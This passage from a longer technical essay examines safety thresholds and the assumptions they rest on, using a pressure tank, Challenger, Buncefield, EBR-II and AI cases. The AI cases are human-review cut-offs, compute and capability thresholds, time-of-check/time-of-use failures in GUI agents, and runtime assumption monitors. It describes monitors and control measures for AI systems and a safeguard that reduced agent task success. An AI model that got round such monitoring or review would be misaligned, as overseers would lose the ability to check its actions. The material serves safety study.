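Without a vent, the designer can use the lowest threshold within the horizon. Over a 20-step horizon, that threshold is 80, so the machine stops at 76 and the tank lasts until step 24. If the engineers know only that the walls lose between 1 and 2 per step, they have to assume 2. The tracking rule then stops the machine at 84, and the vent has to release 2 per step.

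### The extra term in a barrier function

For a system that moves continuously, the barrier function h now depends on time as well as on the state x. It can change because the system moves or because the edge of the safe set moves, so the condition becomes

∂h/∂t + (∂h/∂x) · (dx/dt) ≥ −α(h).

The ordinary condition lacks the term ∂h/∂t. For the tank, h = c(t) − p, where c(t) is the bursting pressure at time t. If c falls at a rate of 1, ∂h/∂t is −1 and the condition is

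dp/dt ≤ α(h) − 1.

On the edge α(h) is zero, so the pressure has to fall at a rate of at least 1. Further inside, the requirement is looser. With α(h) = h/5, for example, the controller can hold the pressure steady as long as the gap is at least 5, and has to start venting when the gap is smaller. The ordinary condition allows a controller to hold the pressure steady at the edge, and the edge then moves past it.

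A vent that can lower the pressure at a rate of 1 satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, but a weaker vent violates it near the edge. This is the same requirement as v ≥ w. If the threshold rises instead, the extra term is positive and the controller has more freedom.

### A cut-off that depends on the backlog

A fixed trigger level can become wrong even if the point of harm never moves. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a company that lets an AI system decide most cases, such as card payments that may be fraudulent. Each case has a risk score s between 0 and 1, and cases at or above a cut-off go to human reviewers.

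The best cut-off depends on the number of cases already with the reviewers, q, and on the AI's reliability, θ, which switches at random between a normal state and degraded ones. In a degraded state, the same score goes with a higher expected cost of error. Let V(q, θ) be the lowest achievable expected future cost. Adding one case to the backlog then costs V(q+1, θ) − V(q, θ) in delays, on top of the reviewer's fee f. The best policy sends a case to a reviewer exactly when

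c(s, θ) ≥ f + V(q+1, θ) − V(q, θ),

where c(s, θ) is the expected cost of letting the AI decide. This cost rises with s, so for each combination of backlog and reliability there is a single cut-off.

Suppose c is 100s when the AI is reliable and 200s when it is degraded, and the fee is 10. One more case costs 5 in delays with a short backlog and 30 with a long one, rising to 8 and 34 when the AI is degraded. The best cut-offs are then:

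| | Short backlog | Long backlog |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliable | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| AI degraded | 0.09 | 0.22 |

A company with one fixed cut-off can be right in at most one of these four situations.

Wang and Rachev prove that the cut-off never falls as the backlog grows, provided that each additional case adds at least as much delay as the one before. They argue for this condition by induction but only sketch the step for new arrivals.

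The other result, that the cut-off never rises as the AI gets less reliable, needs a stronger assumption because degradation has two opposite effects. Errors cost more, which favours a lower cut-off. But the company also expects more cases to need review, which makes each place in the queue more valuable and favours a higher cut-off. Wang and Rachev assume that the smallest increase in c across all scores is at least as large as the largest increase in the cost of delay across all backlogs.

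That assumption is hard to satisfy. In the example, a case with a score of 0 causes no loss in either state, so the smallest increase is zero and the assumption fails, even though the cut-off does fall. If degradation raised the loss from delay with a long backlog from 30 to more than 70, the cut-off would rise above 0.40, and the AI would decide more cases when it was least reliable.

These cut-offs minimise cost but don't guarantee safety. To guarantee safety, a company has to set a maximum cut-off for each state of the AI, so that a minimum share of cases goes to reviewers. Suppose 10 cases arrive per minute, the AI is degraded a quarter of the time, and reviewers must see 20% of cases when it is reliable and 60% when it is degraded. Reviewers must then see an average of 10 × (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 3 cases per minute.

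Wang and Rachev show that if the reviewers can handle more cases than this average, some policy respects the maximum cut-offs and keeps the expected backlog finite. If they can handle only less than the average, every policy either breaks the safety limit or lets the backlog grow without limit. Even reviewers who can handle 4 cases per minute fall behind by 2 per minute while the AI is degraded.

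### O-ring damage before Challenger

The limits people set can move while the danger stays where it was. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

The design of the shuttle's booster rockets allowed for no damage to the O-rings that sealed their joints. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. Tests later suggested that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, and engineers came to treat erosion within that margin as acceptable. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal, though the ring behind it held. NASA managers then placed a formal constraint on launches but waived it for every flight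 that followed.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. She argues that managers mostly followed the safety rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to the schedule as many people had assumed, and that an engineering analysis supported each decision. But each analysis started from the damage accepted on earlier flights, so the limit moved a little at a time without anyone deciding to abandon the original one.

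The tank shows the flaw in such reasoning. If the written limit is 90 and the gauge once reads 91 without a burst, the owner learns only that the bursting pressure was above 91 that day. That doesn't support a new limit of 94, or even a limit of 91 for the next day if the walls are corroding. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission, and the 24 earlier flights without a disaster were too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk as high as 11.7% per flight.

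The point of harm was also lower than usual that morning, because cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at about 36 degrees.

### Fixed limits on computation

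Some AI laws set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, because developers can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The computation needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as an example. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. A developer could then reach that capability while staying far below a limit set at 10²⁵ operations. To keep covering it, the limit would have to fall by two thirds every year.

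Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on what the law is meant to cover. It has to fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to cover a fixed capability, such as help with making a weapon, but it has to rise if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models of the day, because cheaper computing brings more ordinary models above it. The Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold.

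A model can also become more capable after training, for example when developers find better ways to use it. The danger can therefore grow even if training computation stays the same. To account for this, Anthropic's policy in 2024 required a new assessment after six months of such improvements, even without a large increase in computation.

### Revisions to companies' capability thresholds

Many AI companies instead define thresholds by what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, and all twelve provided for updates.

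The changelog in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and an announcement by Google DeepMind (2025) record these changes to the three largest developers' frameworks:

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reduced the capability levels to High and Critical and moved persuasion outside the framework |
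| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added "tracked" capability levels in some areas |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Revised how it applies the AI research threshold |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
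| July 2026 | Anthropic | Revised the AI research threshold again |

The current documents give the companies wide discretion over further changes. Changes to Anthropic's policy are "proposed by the CEO and RSO, and approved by the Board" (the RSO is the officer responsible for the policy), in consultation with a trust that oversees the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give outsiders advance notice. Google DeepMind writes in *Frontier Safety* that it will develop its framework "as we identify new and emerging risks". OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will "continue to use and evolve" its thresholds. None of these passages specifies what evidence would justify a looser threshold.

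Anthropic sets such a test for its safety goals, which it tries not to weaken "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The clause on changing the policy has no equivalent test.

### A threshold redefined as models approached it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to judge a revision. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company said the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

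The revision took effect on 8 July. METR later used confidential data to examine the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just short of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that progress had crossed it.

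On 10 November Anthropic declared in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements lag behind events, which is also why the tracking rule uses the bursting pressure at the next step. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because it hasn't published enough of the evidence.

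The declaration is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep redefining the threshold to avoid crossing it. This evidence is weaker than it would have been under the earlier policy, because crossing the threshold now has milder consequences. Crossing it calls for stronger security and monitoring, and makes an outside review compulsory if the company's risk report is heavily redacted, but does not by itself require a pause. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

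### Whether revisions follow knowledge or convenience

Some revisions clearly reflect what a company has learned. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The company adopted this threshold as a placeholder while it worked out the real threats, and a year later it concluded that these abilities didn't require those safeguards. OpenAI's removal of its Low and Medium levels may have changed little in practice, since the company was already willing to release models at those levels. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the lower levels helped people see how far a model had moved towards the dangerous levels.

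Loosening a rule can also be more honest than keeping it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* criticises the loss of the commitment to pause but concludes that admitting constraints is better than retaining promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep. The company argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. This claim about competition may be true, but it gives no reason to think the capabilities are less dangerous than before.

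The timing of a revision can be suspicious. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released the first model under that standard. It argued that the relevant threats didn't depend on these insiders stealing the model. The argument may be correct, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, when no release depended on it.

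The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold without apparent harm to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. He accepts that companies must be able to loosen rules, because otherwise nobody could risk making them strict. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and wants companies to make real sacrifices even when a rule looks foolish. Outside checks could help enforce such a bar. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises Google DeepMind's new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability.

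A company can make a later revision easier to trust by publishing in advance which findings would lead to it. Reyes and colleagues' proposal does this by writing a higher limit for 1,000 measurements into the standard before anyone takes them. If the company chose the same limit after seeing high readings, outsiders could not tell whether it would have chosen it without them.

Revisions to the margin need particular care. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the dangerous level. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The number six was hard to justify, but a conservative designer who doesn't know how far away the danger point is makes the margin larger, as the tank's operator did when the gauge could be wrong by 5.

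## How failures of the assumptions combine

Each repaired rule for the tank dealt with one false assumption and assumed the others were true. In a real tank, several assumptions can be false at once, and one failure can hide another.

### Failures that go unnoticed

Observability differs from the other assumptions because people need it to notice that the others have failed. An accurate gauge shows when the machine adds 12 instead of 4. But if the gauge can be wrong by up to 5 in either direction, and its error changes between readings, the difference between two readings can be off by up to 10. A normal run can then look like anything from a fall of 6 to a rise of 14, and a surge can look like a rise of anywhere from 2 to 22, so only a rise of more than 14 proves that the machine surged.

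A gauge with a fixed error would still show the surge exactly, but not how close the pressure is to 100. Which failures become silent therefore depends on which information is missing.

Failures of the other assumptions can also hide each other. Random variation can mask a slow change, as it does in flood records. Collecting more records will eventually reveal the change if it continues, but it won't reveal something that the gauge can't measure.

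On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. At 3.05 a.m. its gauge stuck. The level on the control room screen stopped rising, so none of the three alarms linked to the gauge could sound. At 5.37 a.m. petrol began to spill from the roof, and soon after 6 a.m. the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

Because the gauge had failed, the supervisors also missed a change in the flow. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, they had no display of the flow rate in the pipeline that fed the tank. In theory they could work it out from how fast the level rose, but only with a working gauge. Shortly before the explosion, the flow increased from 550 to 900 cubic metres per hour without their knowledge. An increase of that size cuts the time it takes to fill 1,000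 cubic metres of free space from 109 minutes to 67.

A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the pipeline valves. It didn't work, because the contractor had not fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months and the switch was often inoperable, so each device's faults made the site more dependent on the other.

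Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level reading didn't match the filling data. The reading stayed still while petrol flowed in, so this alarm might have exposed the stuck gauge before the tank overflowed.

### A reactor that shut itself down

Some designs need no observation while they run. If the tank's machine could never push the pressure above 90, running it would be safe in every state, so the operator would not need a gauge to decide whether to run it.

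The strictest version of this idea removes the hazard. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) reserves the term "inherent safety" for such cases. A plant that contains nothing combustible, for example, is inherently safe against fire. The glossary adds that removing every hazard appears to be impossible for power reactors of practical size.

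EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in the United States, came close to this ideal for two kinds of accident. On 3 April 1986 its operators ran it at full power, bypassed the automatic shutdowns that normally respond to a loss of coolant flow, and switched off the pumps. As the reactor heated up, its materials expanded, which slowed the chain reaction and reduced the power without any action by the operators or the control system. In another test that day, the operators blocked the normal removal of heat from the sodium. The reactor again shut itself down, and neither test damaged it.

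Yet the engineers had observed the reactor extensively beforehand. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes how they varied the coolant flow by 30% and measured how the power responded. They started the loss-of-flow tests at about 17% power and repeated the key measurements just before the final tests. They also added a special emergency shutdown, triggered by temperatures inside the core, in case equipment failed.

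The reactor's natural response also had limits. A control rod moving out of the core could easily have overpowered that response, so the engineers cut the power to the rod motors. At high power, the reactor would have needed the emergency shutdown if the pumps had stopped too abruptly.

Safety therefore doesn't always require observability during operation, but someone still has to check that the design has the necessary properties and keeps them. The IAEA warns that parts which work without signals or power can still corrode or slowly deform. If nobody inspects them, these changes may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

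### How the margins add up in the tank

Suppose the tank has several of the earlier faults at once. The gauge can be wrong by 5, a run can add up to 12, and the pressure briefly rises by 6 when the machine stops. The operator may run the machine only if the worst combination is still safe:

(m + 5) + 12 + 6 < 100, which means m < 77.

If each run adds the usual 4, the machine runs at 60, 64 and 68. At 72 the gauge may read 77, in which case the machine stops after three runs instead of nine. If the gauge reads low, the machine can run up to six times, but the operator can't count on that.

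Corrosion may also lower the bursting pressure by up to 10 between inspections. The operator then has to assume a bursting pressure of 90 instead of 100, and may run the machine only when the gauge reads below 67. In the table, assured runs are those the rule permits regardless of the gauge error, as long as each run adds 4.

| Allowances in the rule | Machine runs on readings below | Assured runs from 60 |
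|---|---|---|
| Usual rise of 4 only | 96 | 9 |
| Gauge error of 5 added | 91 | 7 |
| Rises of up to 12 instead of 4 | 83 | 5 |
| Stopping surge of 6 added | 77 | 3 |
| Unseen threshold fall of 10 added | 67 | 1 |

The walls can keep weakening while the machine is off, so even the last assured run is safe in the long term only if stopping the machine also vents the pressure.

The gauge error counts twice, once in the margin and again when a high reading stops the machine early. If the error could reach 6, no run would be guaranteed.

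Only a guarantee without exceptions requires adding up the worst cases. If a rise of 12 happens once in a thousand runs, an owner could allow for the usual 4 and have three assured runs instead of one. Runs at 72 and 76 could then burst a weakened tank, with a total risk of up to 0.2% per filling. The owner can't treat the stopping surge this way, because it happens every time.

Better information also recovers lost runs, without this added risk. A gauge accurate to within 1 would raise the number of assured runs from one to three. Inspections frequent enough to limit the unseen fall in the threshold to 2 would do the same. With both, the tank would have five assured runs.

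### Why operators bypass cautious rules

A machine that may have to stop after one run is almost useless, so the operator has a reason to ignore the rule. On most days, ignoring it would do no harm. If the gauge is accurate, every run adds 4 and the walls are sound, the operator can continue to 92, and the surge on stopping peaks at 98. Each harmless override then looks like evidence that the rule is too strict, as O-ring erosion that didn't cause an accident did before Challenger. But the proof applies only if the operator follows the rule, so it no longer guarantees safety once overrides are routine.

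The eight supervisors at Buncefield each used the tank alarms in their own way. Sometimes they let the level pass the "high" alarm. Less often, they filled a tank to the "high-high" alarm or beyond because storage space was short. The site's fuel throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and the written procedures didn't explain when, if ever, filling above an alarm level was acceptable. This is good evidence that operators pass trigger levels under pressure, but it doesn't show that these levels were too cautious. An ignored alarm also didn't cause the overflow, since the gauge alarms never sounded that night.

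Too much caution can also make software less useful. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, tested AI agents that operate a computer by looking at a screenshot, then clicking or typing. One safeguard checked the area around the target just before each click and made the agent decide again if it had changed. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, the agent succeeded 33.3% of the time with this safeguard and 39.5% without it, because the check couldn't distinguish harmless refreshes from changes that mattered. The difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, but a smaller agent also did slightly worse with the safeguard.

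### A reading that is true when taken and false when used

The safeguard addresses a problem that is easy to mistake for poor observation. Suppose a second machine can also add 4 to the tank's pressure. Following the original rule, the operator correctly reads 92 and decides that one more run is safe. Before the run begins, the second machine raises the pressure to 96, so the run takes it to 100 and the tank bursts. A better gauge would not have helped, because the pressure changed after the operator read it.

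Computer scientists call this a "time of check to time of use" problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the classic case. A program with special privileges checks that it may safely use the file with a certain name, then opens the file by that name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to another file.

Fernandez (2026) proves in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* that a separate check cannot guarantee that every action is permissible when it happens. Suppose an action is permissible in state s, but an outside event e can happen at any moment and lead to a state s* in which the action is not permissible.

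1. The checker examines s and correctly approves the action.
2. The event e happens, and the state becomes s*.
3. The system carries out the approved action in s*.

Checking again just before acting shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because e can still happen after the last check. Referring the decision to a supervisor doesn't close it either, because the state can change between approval and action.

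The remedy is to make the check and the action one indivisible step. In the tank example, a lock could keep the second machine off from the moment the operator reads the gauge until the run ends. Databases can do the same with transactions, which group several operations so that no other operation can run between them. Fernandez stresses that the check has to be inside the transaction. If a policy check is followed by a separate transaction, the state can still change between the two.

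The theorem doesn't apply where no outside event can intervene, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic where such events are possible but improbable. The theorem also assumes that the checker never refuses an action that is permissible at that moment. A more cautious checker could refuse such an action in s because e might follow. The tank's operator could do this by adding 4 to the margin for the second machine. But with all the other allowances in place, the machine would then run only on readings below 63, and no run would be assured.

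### When nothing can hold the world still

Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers give an outside program, such as an AI agent, no standard way to freeze a page while the program decides what to do. The gap between observation and action can also be long. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds over ten desktop tasks.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on pages that changed during this gap, and every agent failed with at least one type of change. In one task, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. Agents that identified a button through the page's code, rather than by its position on the screen, often avoided clicking on something that had moved into its place. This didn't help with the ticket, because the button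 stayed the same and only the price changed.

Their remedy records changes to the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if it finds any. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Su and colleagues instead use a small model that monitors the screen continuously and interrupts the agent when something relevant changes. On desktop tasks, this reduced the share of steps in which the agent acted on an outdated screen from 17.4% to 8.3%. The monitor can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can reason, because every observation is out of date before the agent acts.

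Whoever controls the state can often check a condition and act on it in one indivisible step, which a visitor can't do. For example, a ticket seller could accept orders of the form "buy only if the price is at most $600" and check the price at the moment of sale.

Nature offers no such service. Chang (2026), in *TRW*, considers rescuers who have to decide whether a flooded channel is still passable for a boat. In a simplified model, the water level drifts at random, with a standard deviation of σ√t after time t. The latest usable measurement is at least δ old and put the level a distance d below the limit. The probability that the level is over the limit when the rescuers act is then at least

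Φ(−d / (σ√δ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If d is 20 centimetres, σ is 10 centimetres per square root of an hour and δ is one hour, this minimum is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. If the level has to stay below the limit for the whole hour, the risk doubles to 4.6%.

Measuring more often can't remove this risk, because every measurement takes at least δ to become usable. Better predictions from the same measurements can't remove it either, because in this model the later drift is independent of everything measured so far. Repairs afterwards help only with actions that people can reverse. The rescuers can always hold back, but Chang counts that as a loss, because they then fail to reach people.

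The minimum risk is above zero because random drift in the model has no upper limit. If an engineer can justify a maximum rate of rise, such as 30 centimetres per hour, a margin of more than 30 centimetres covers a delay of one hour. The guarantee is then absolute again, as long as that maximum is correct.

### What can replace each assumption

| Assumption | What it allows in a proof | How its failure shows | Weaker assumption that can replace it | Price |
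|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Using the reading as if it were the state | Often not at all, unless another source contradicts the reading | The error has a known limit | An earlier trigger level, and unnecessary stops when readings are too high |
| Determinism | Calculating a single next state | A change that the model rules out, if the sensors can detect it | The model includes every possible result | Preparing for the worst result at every step |
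| Monotonicity | Checking only the worst end of a range, and treating the intervention as always safe | Danger rises after a step meant to reduce it | The intervention is safe in every state where the rule uses it | Intervening earlier, or checking many more cases |
| Stationarity of the environment | Applying past measurements to the future | A drift in the records, often after a long delay | The change has a known limit over the horizon | Larger margins and a continuing need for new data |
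| Stationarity of the threshold | Using the same danger line at every step | An inspection finds it, or harm occurs at a level that used to be safe | The threshold falls by at most a known amount between inspections | Regular inspections, and a stopping action that lowers the danger as fast as the threshold falls |

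## How the assumptions are justified and checked in practice

The proof assumes each allowance in the tank's final rule, such as the gauge error of at most 5, so the evidence for these numbers has to come from elsewhere.

### Where the evidence comes from

Physical law and design give the strongest support, because they can rule out an outcome instead of making it improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Showing that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material to explode at all is much more convincing than showing that a melting core is very unlikely to form the wrong arrangement. Similarly, if each run of the tank's machine empties one cylinder of gas into the tank, the size of the cylinder limits the rise. This limit holds even if the machine fails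 in a way that nobody has thought of, provided nobody fits a larger cylinder.

An engineer can bench-test the gauge by comparing it with a reference instrument at several pressures, but the result covers only that gauge on that day. The bursting pressure is harder to test because finding it destroys the tank. The engineer has to burst another tank of the same make and assume that the two are alike.

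Operating records show how often surges happen and whether that rate has drifted. They can't reveal a constant gauge error if all the readings come from the same gauge.

Experts have to judge the rest, including whether the list of possible outcomes is complete. Nuclear engineers, for example, choose "design basis events", such as the largest tsunami they judge credible, and design the plant to withstand events up to that severity.

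Justifying and checking the assumptions goes wrong more often than the proofs do. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace failures instead to requirements that didn't cover every hazard. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A single faulty sensor could cause its flight-control software to push the nose down, and the engineers had not accounted for how likely or dangerous such a fault was.

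| Evidence | What it supports best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law and design | Limits on what one step can do, and which direction is safer | Whether the real system still matches the design |
| Bench tests | The gauge's accuracy and the threshold at the time of the test | Wear, and conditions outside the test |
| Operating records | Failure rates and past stationarity | Future changes, and errors common to all the records |
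| Expert judgement | The completeness of the model | Whatever the experts fail to imagine |
| Monitoring in use | Determinism and stationarity during operation | Violations that don't affect the readings |

### How much failure-free operation is enough

Suppose the tank has been filled n times without bursting, and the owner wants to know how high the risk p of a burst per filling could still be.

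1. If the fillings are independent and all have the same risk, the chance of no burst is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) for small p.
2. For 95% confidence, the owner rules out every p that would make this chance less than 5%.
3. The chance is less than 5% when pn is more than −ln(0.05), or about 3. The owner therefore needs about 3/p fillings without a burst.

3,000 fillings without a burst support a risk below 0.1% per filling. If one tank bursts during the test, the owner needs about 4,700 fillings to support the same claim.

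For a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, the same rule requires three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply similar reasoning to a program required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

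Finding and repairing faults doesn't shorten the tests enough. Butler and Finelli use data from six experimental programs that became more reliable with each repair. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

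Rarely used systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Flight-control software doesn't benefit, because it processes ten or more inputs per second.

### What an update does to the record

The 3/p rule assumes a stationary system, because it uses the same p for every filling. Butler and Finelli point out that if the risk changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. A run of 3,000 fillings without a burst is about equally likely whether the risk stays at 0.1% or climbs steadily from zero to 0.2%. If it has climbed, the next filling is twice as likely to cause a burst as the owner thinks.

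A record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Software may run for millions of hours in one product and fail in another that gives it different inputs.

A software update replaces the software that the record describes, so a strict assessor would start counting again from zero. A more lenient one would estimate the chance that the update has introduced a fault. Suppose the tank's machine gets a new control program with a 1% chance of containing a fault that bursts the tank in one filling out of ten. By the formula for a flawed argument, this adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%, to the risk of the next filling, which is as much as the entire risk that could not be ruled out after the 3,000 fillings.

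In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the crash to argue that safety assessments of AI services should cover how the developer distributes updates.

An engineer can keep using the old record by proving that the new program always gives the machine the same commands as the old one. This proof supports the assumption that the software is stationary, but the walls and the gauge may still have changed.

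### Checking the model at every step

Tests and records cover only past behavior, so some designs also check the assumptions during operation. The simplest assumption monitor compares each step with the model. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, derives this check from the verified model and proves that the original safety proof covers every step that passes.

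For a tank whose machine adds at most 12 per run, the check after each run is

0 ≤ p(t+1) − p(t) ≤ 12.

If the machine jams at 60 and adds 20, the check fails at 80, and the operator can stop the machine and investigate. If it jams at 84, the tank bursts before anyone can act on the failed check. And where gauge errors can hide a surge, a monitor can only estimate how likely the assumption is to hold.

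### Combining confidence in several assumptions

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-step method for combining such estimates into a single level of confidence that the proof applies.

1. **Verify the system under explicit assumptions.** Engineers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and try to verify each one. The boxes that pass define the assumption. The engineers then split it into parts that can be monitored separately, and write down how the parts combine. The proof may need "A₁ and A₂", or only "A₁ or A₂" if either of two sensors is enough.
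2. **Build a calibrated monitor for each part.** Each monitor turns the observations so far into a confidence between 0 and 1. It is calibrated if, for example, the assumption holds in 80% of the cases where the monitor reports 0.8. Engineers adjust the monitor using recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held.
3. **Combine the confidences.** For "A₁ and A₂", one method is to multiply them. A confidence of 0.95 in the gauge and 0.98 in the machine gives 0.931.

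The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. If the combined monitor's confidence in the assumptions never exceeds the chance that they hold by more than e, it also never exceeds the chance of safety by more than e.

A low confidence is harder to interpret, because a system can stay safe after an assumption fails. Ruchkin and colleagues limit how often this happens with two numbers:

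- e₁ is an upper limit on the chance that a run is safe if the model doesn't allow that run at all.
- e₂ is an upper limit on the chance that a run is safe if the model allows it but it violates the assumptions.

Their theorem is that

P(safe | the verified model does not cover the run) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

Every uncovered run belongs to one of the two groups, so its chance of being safe is a weighted average of the two groups' chances and can't exceed the sum of the limits.

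The theorem requires the assumptions to be sufficient for the safety proof, and it is useful only if e₁ and e₂ are small. For them to be small, the model must include nearly all safe behaviour, and the assumptions must not be much stricter than safety requires. "Running adds at most 4" is therefore a better assumption to monitor than "running adds exactly 4". A small limit justifies raising an alarm when an assumption fails, but it doesn't make the system safer.

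### A car in a valley and a vehicle under water

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. In the first, a car with a weak engine must back up the opposite slope before it can climb a hill, and it counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The proof assumes that the starting position and sensor errors lie in the verified region, and that the car moves as the model predicts on the less steep of two possible hills.

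In the second case, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. The proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading lie in the verified region and that the vehicle moves as the model predicts. In a third of runs, a fin could get stuck and make the vehicle turn too slowly.

Only 18% of the car runs that violated the assumptions ended safely, and only 6% of the underwater vehicle runs did, so a violation was a good reason for alarm in both cases.

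The table gives each monitor's calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence that the system would be safe and how often the system was safe.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Verified region | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |

For the car, multiplying the confidences roughly halved the error. For the underwater vehicle, the product's advantage over the better single monitor was much smaller than the variation between repeated tests. In both systems, the product distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones slightly better than either monitor did.

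The product could still overstate the chance of safety, by about 18 percentage points at its worst confidence level in both systems. When Ruchkin and colleagues tuned the underwater vehicle's monitors to be more cautious, this overconfidence disappeared, but the average calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.31. The same tuning didn't make the car's combined monitor noticeably more cautious. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning, but not for the final decision about safety.

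Calibration also assumes stationarity. If real runs differ from the recorded ones, a monitor that was right 80% of the time when it reported 0.8 may be right more or less often than that.

### Failures with a shared cause

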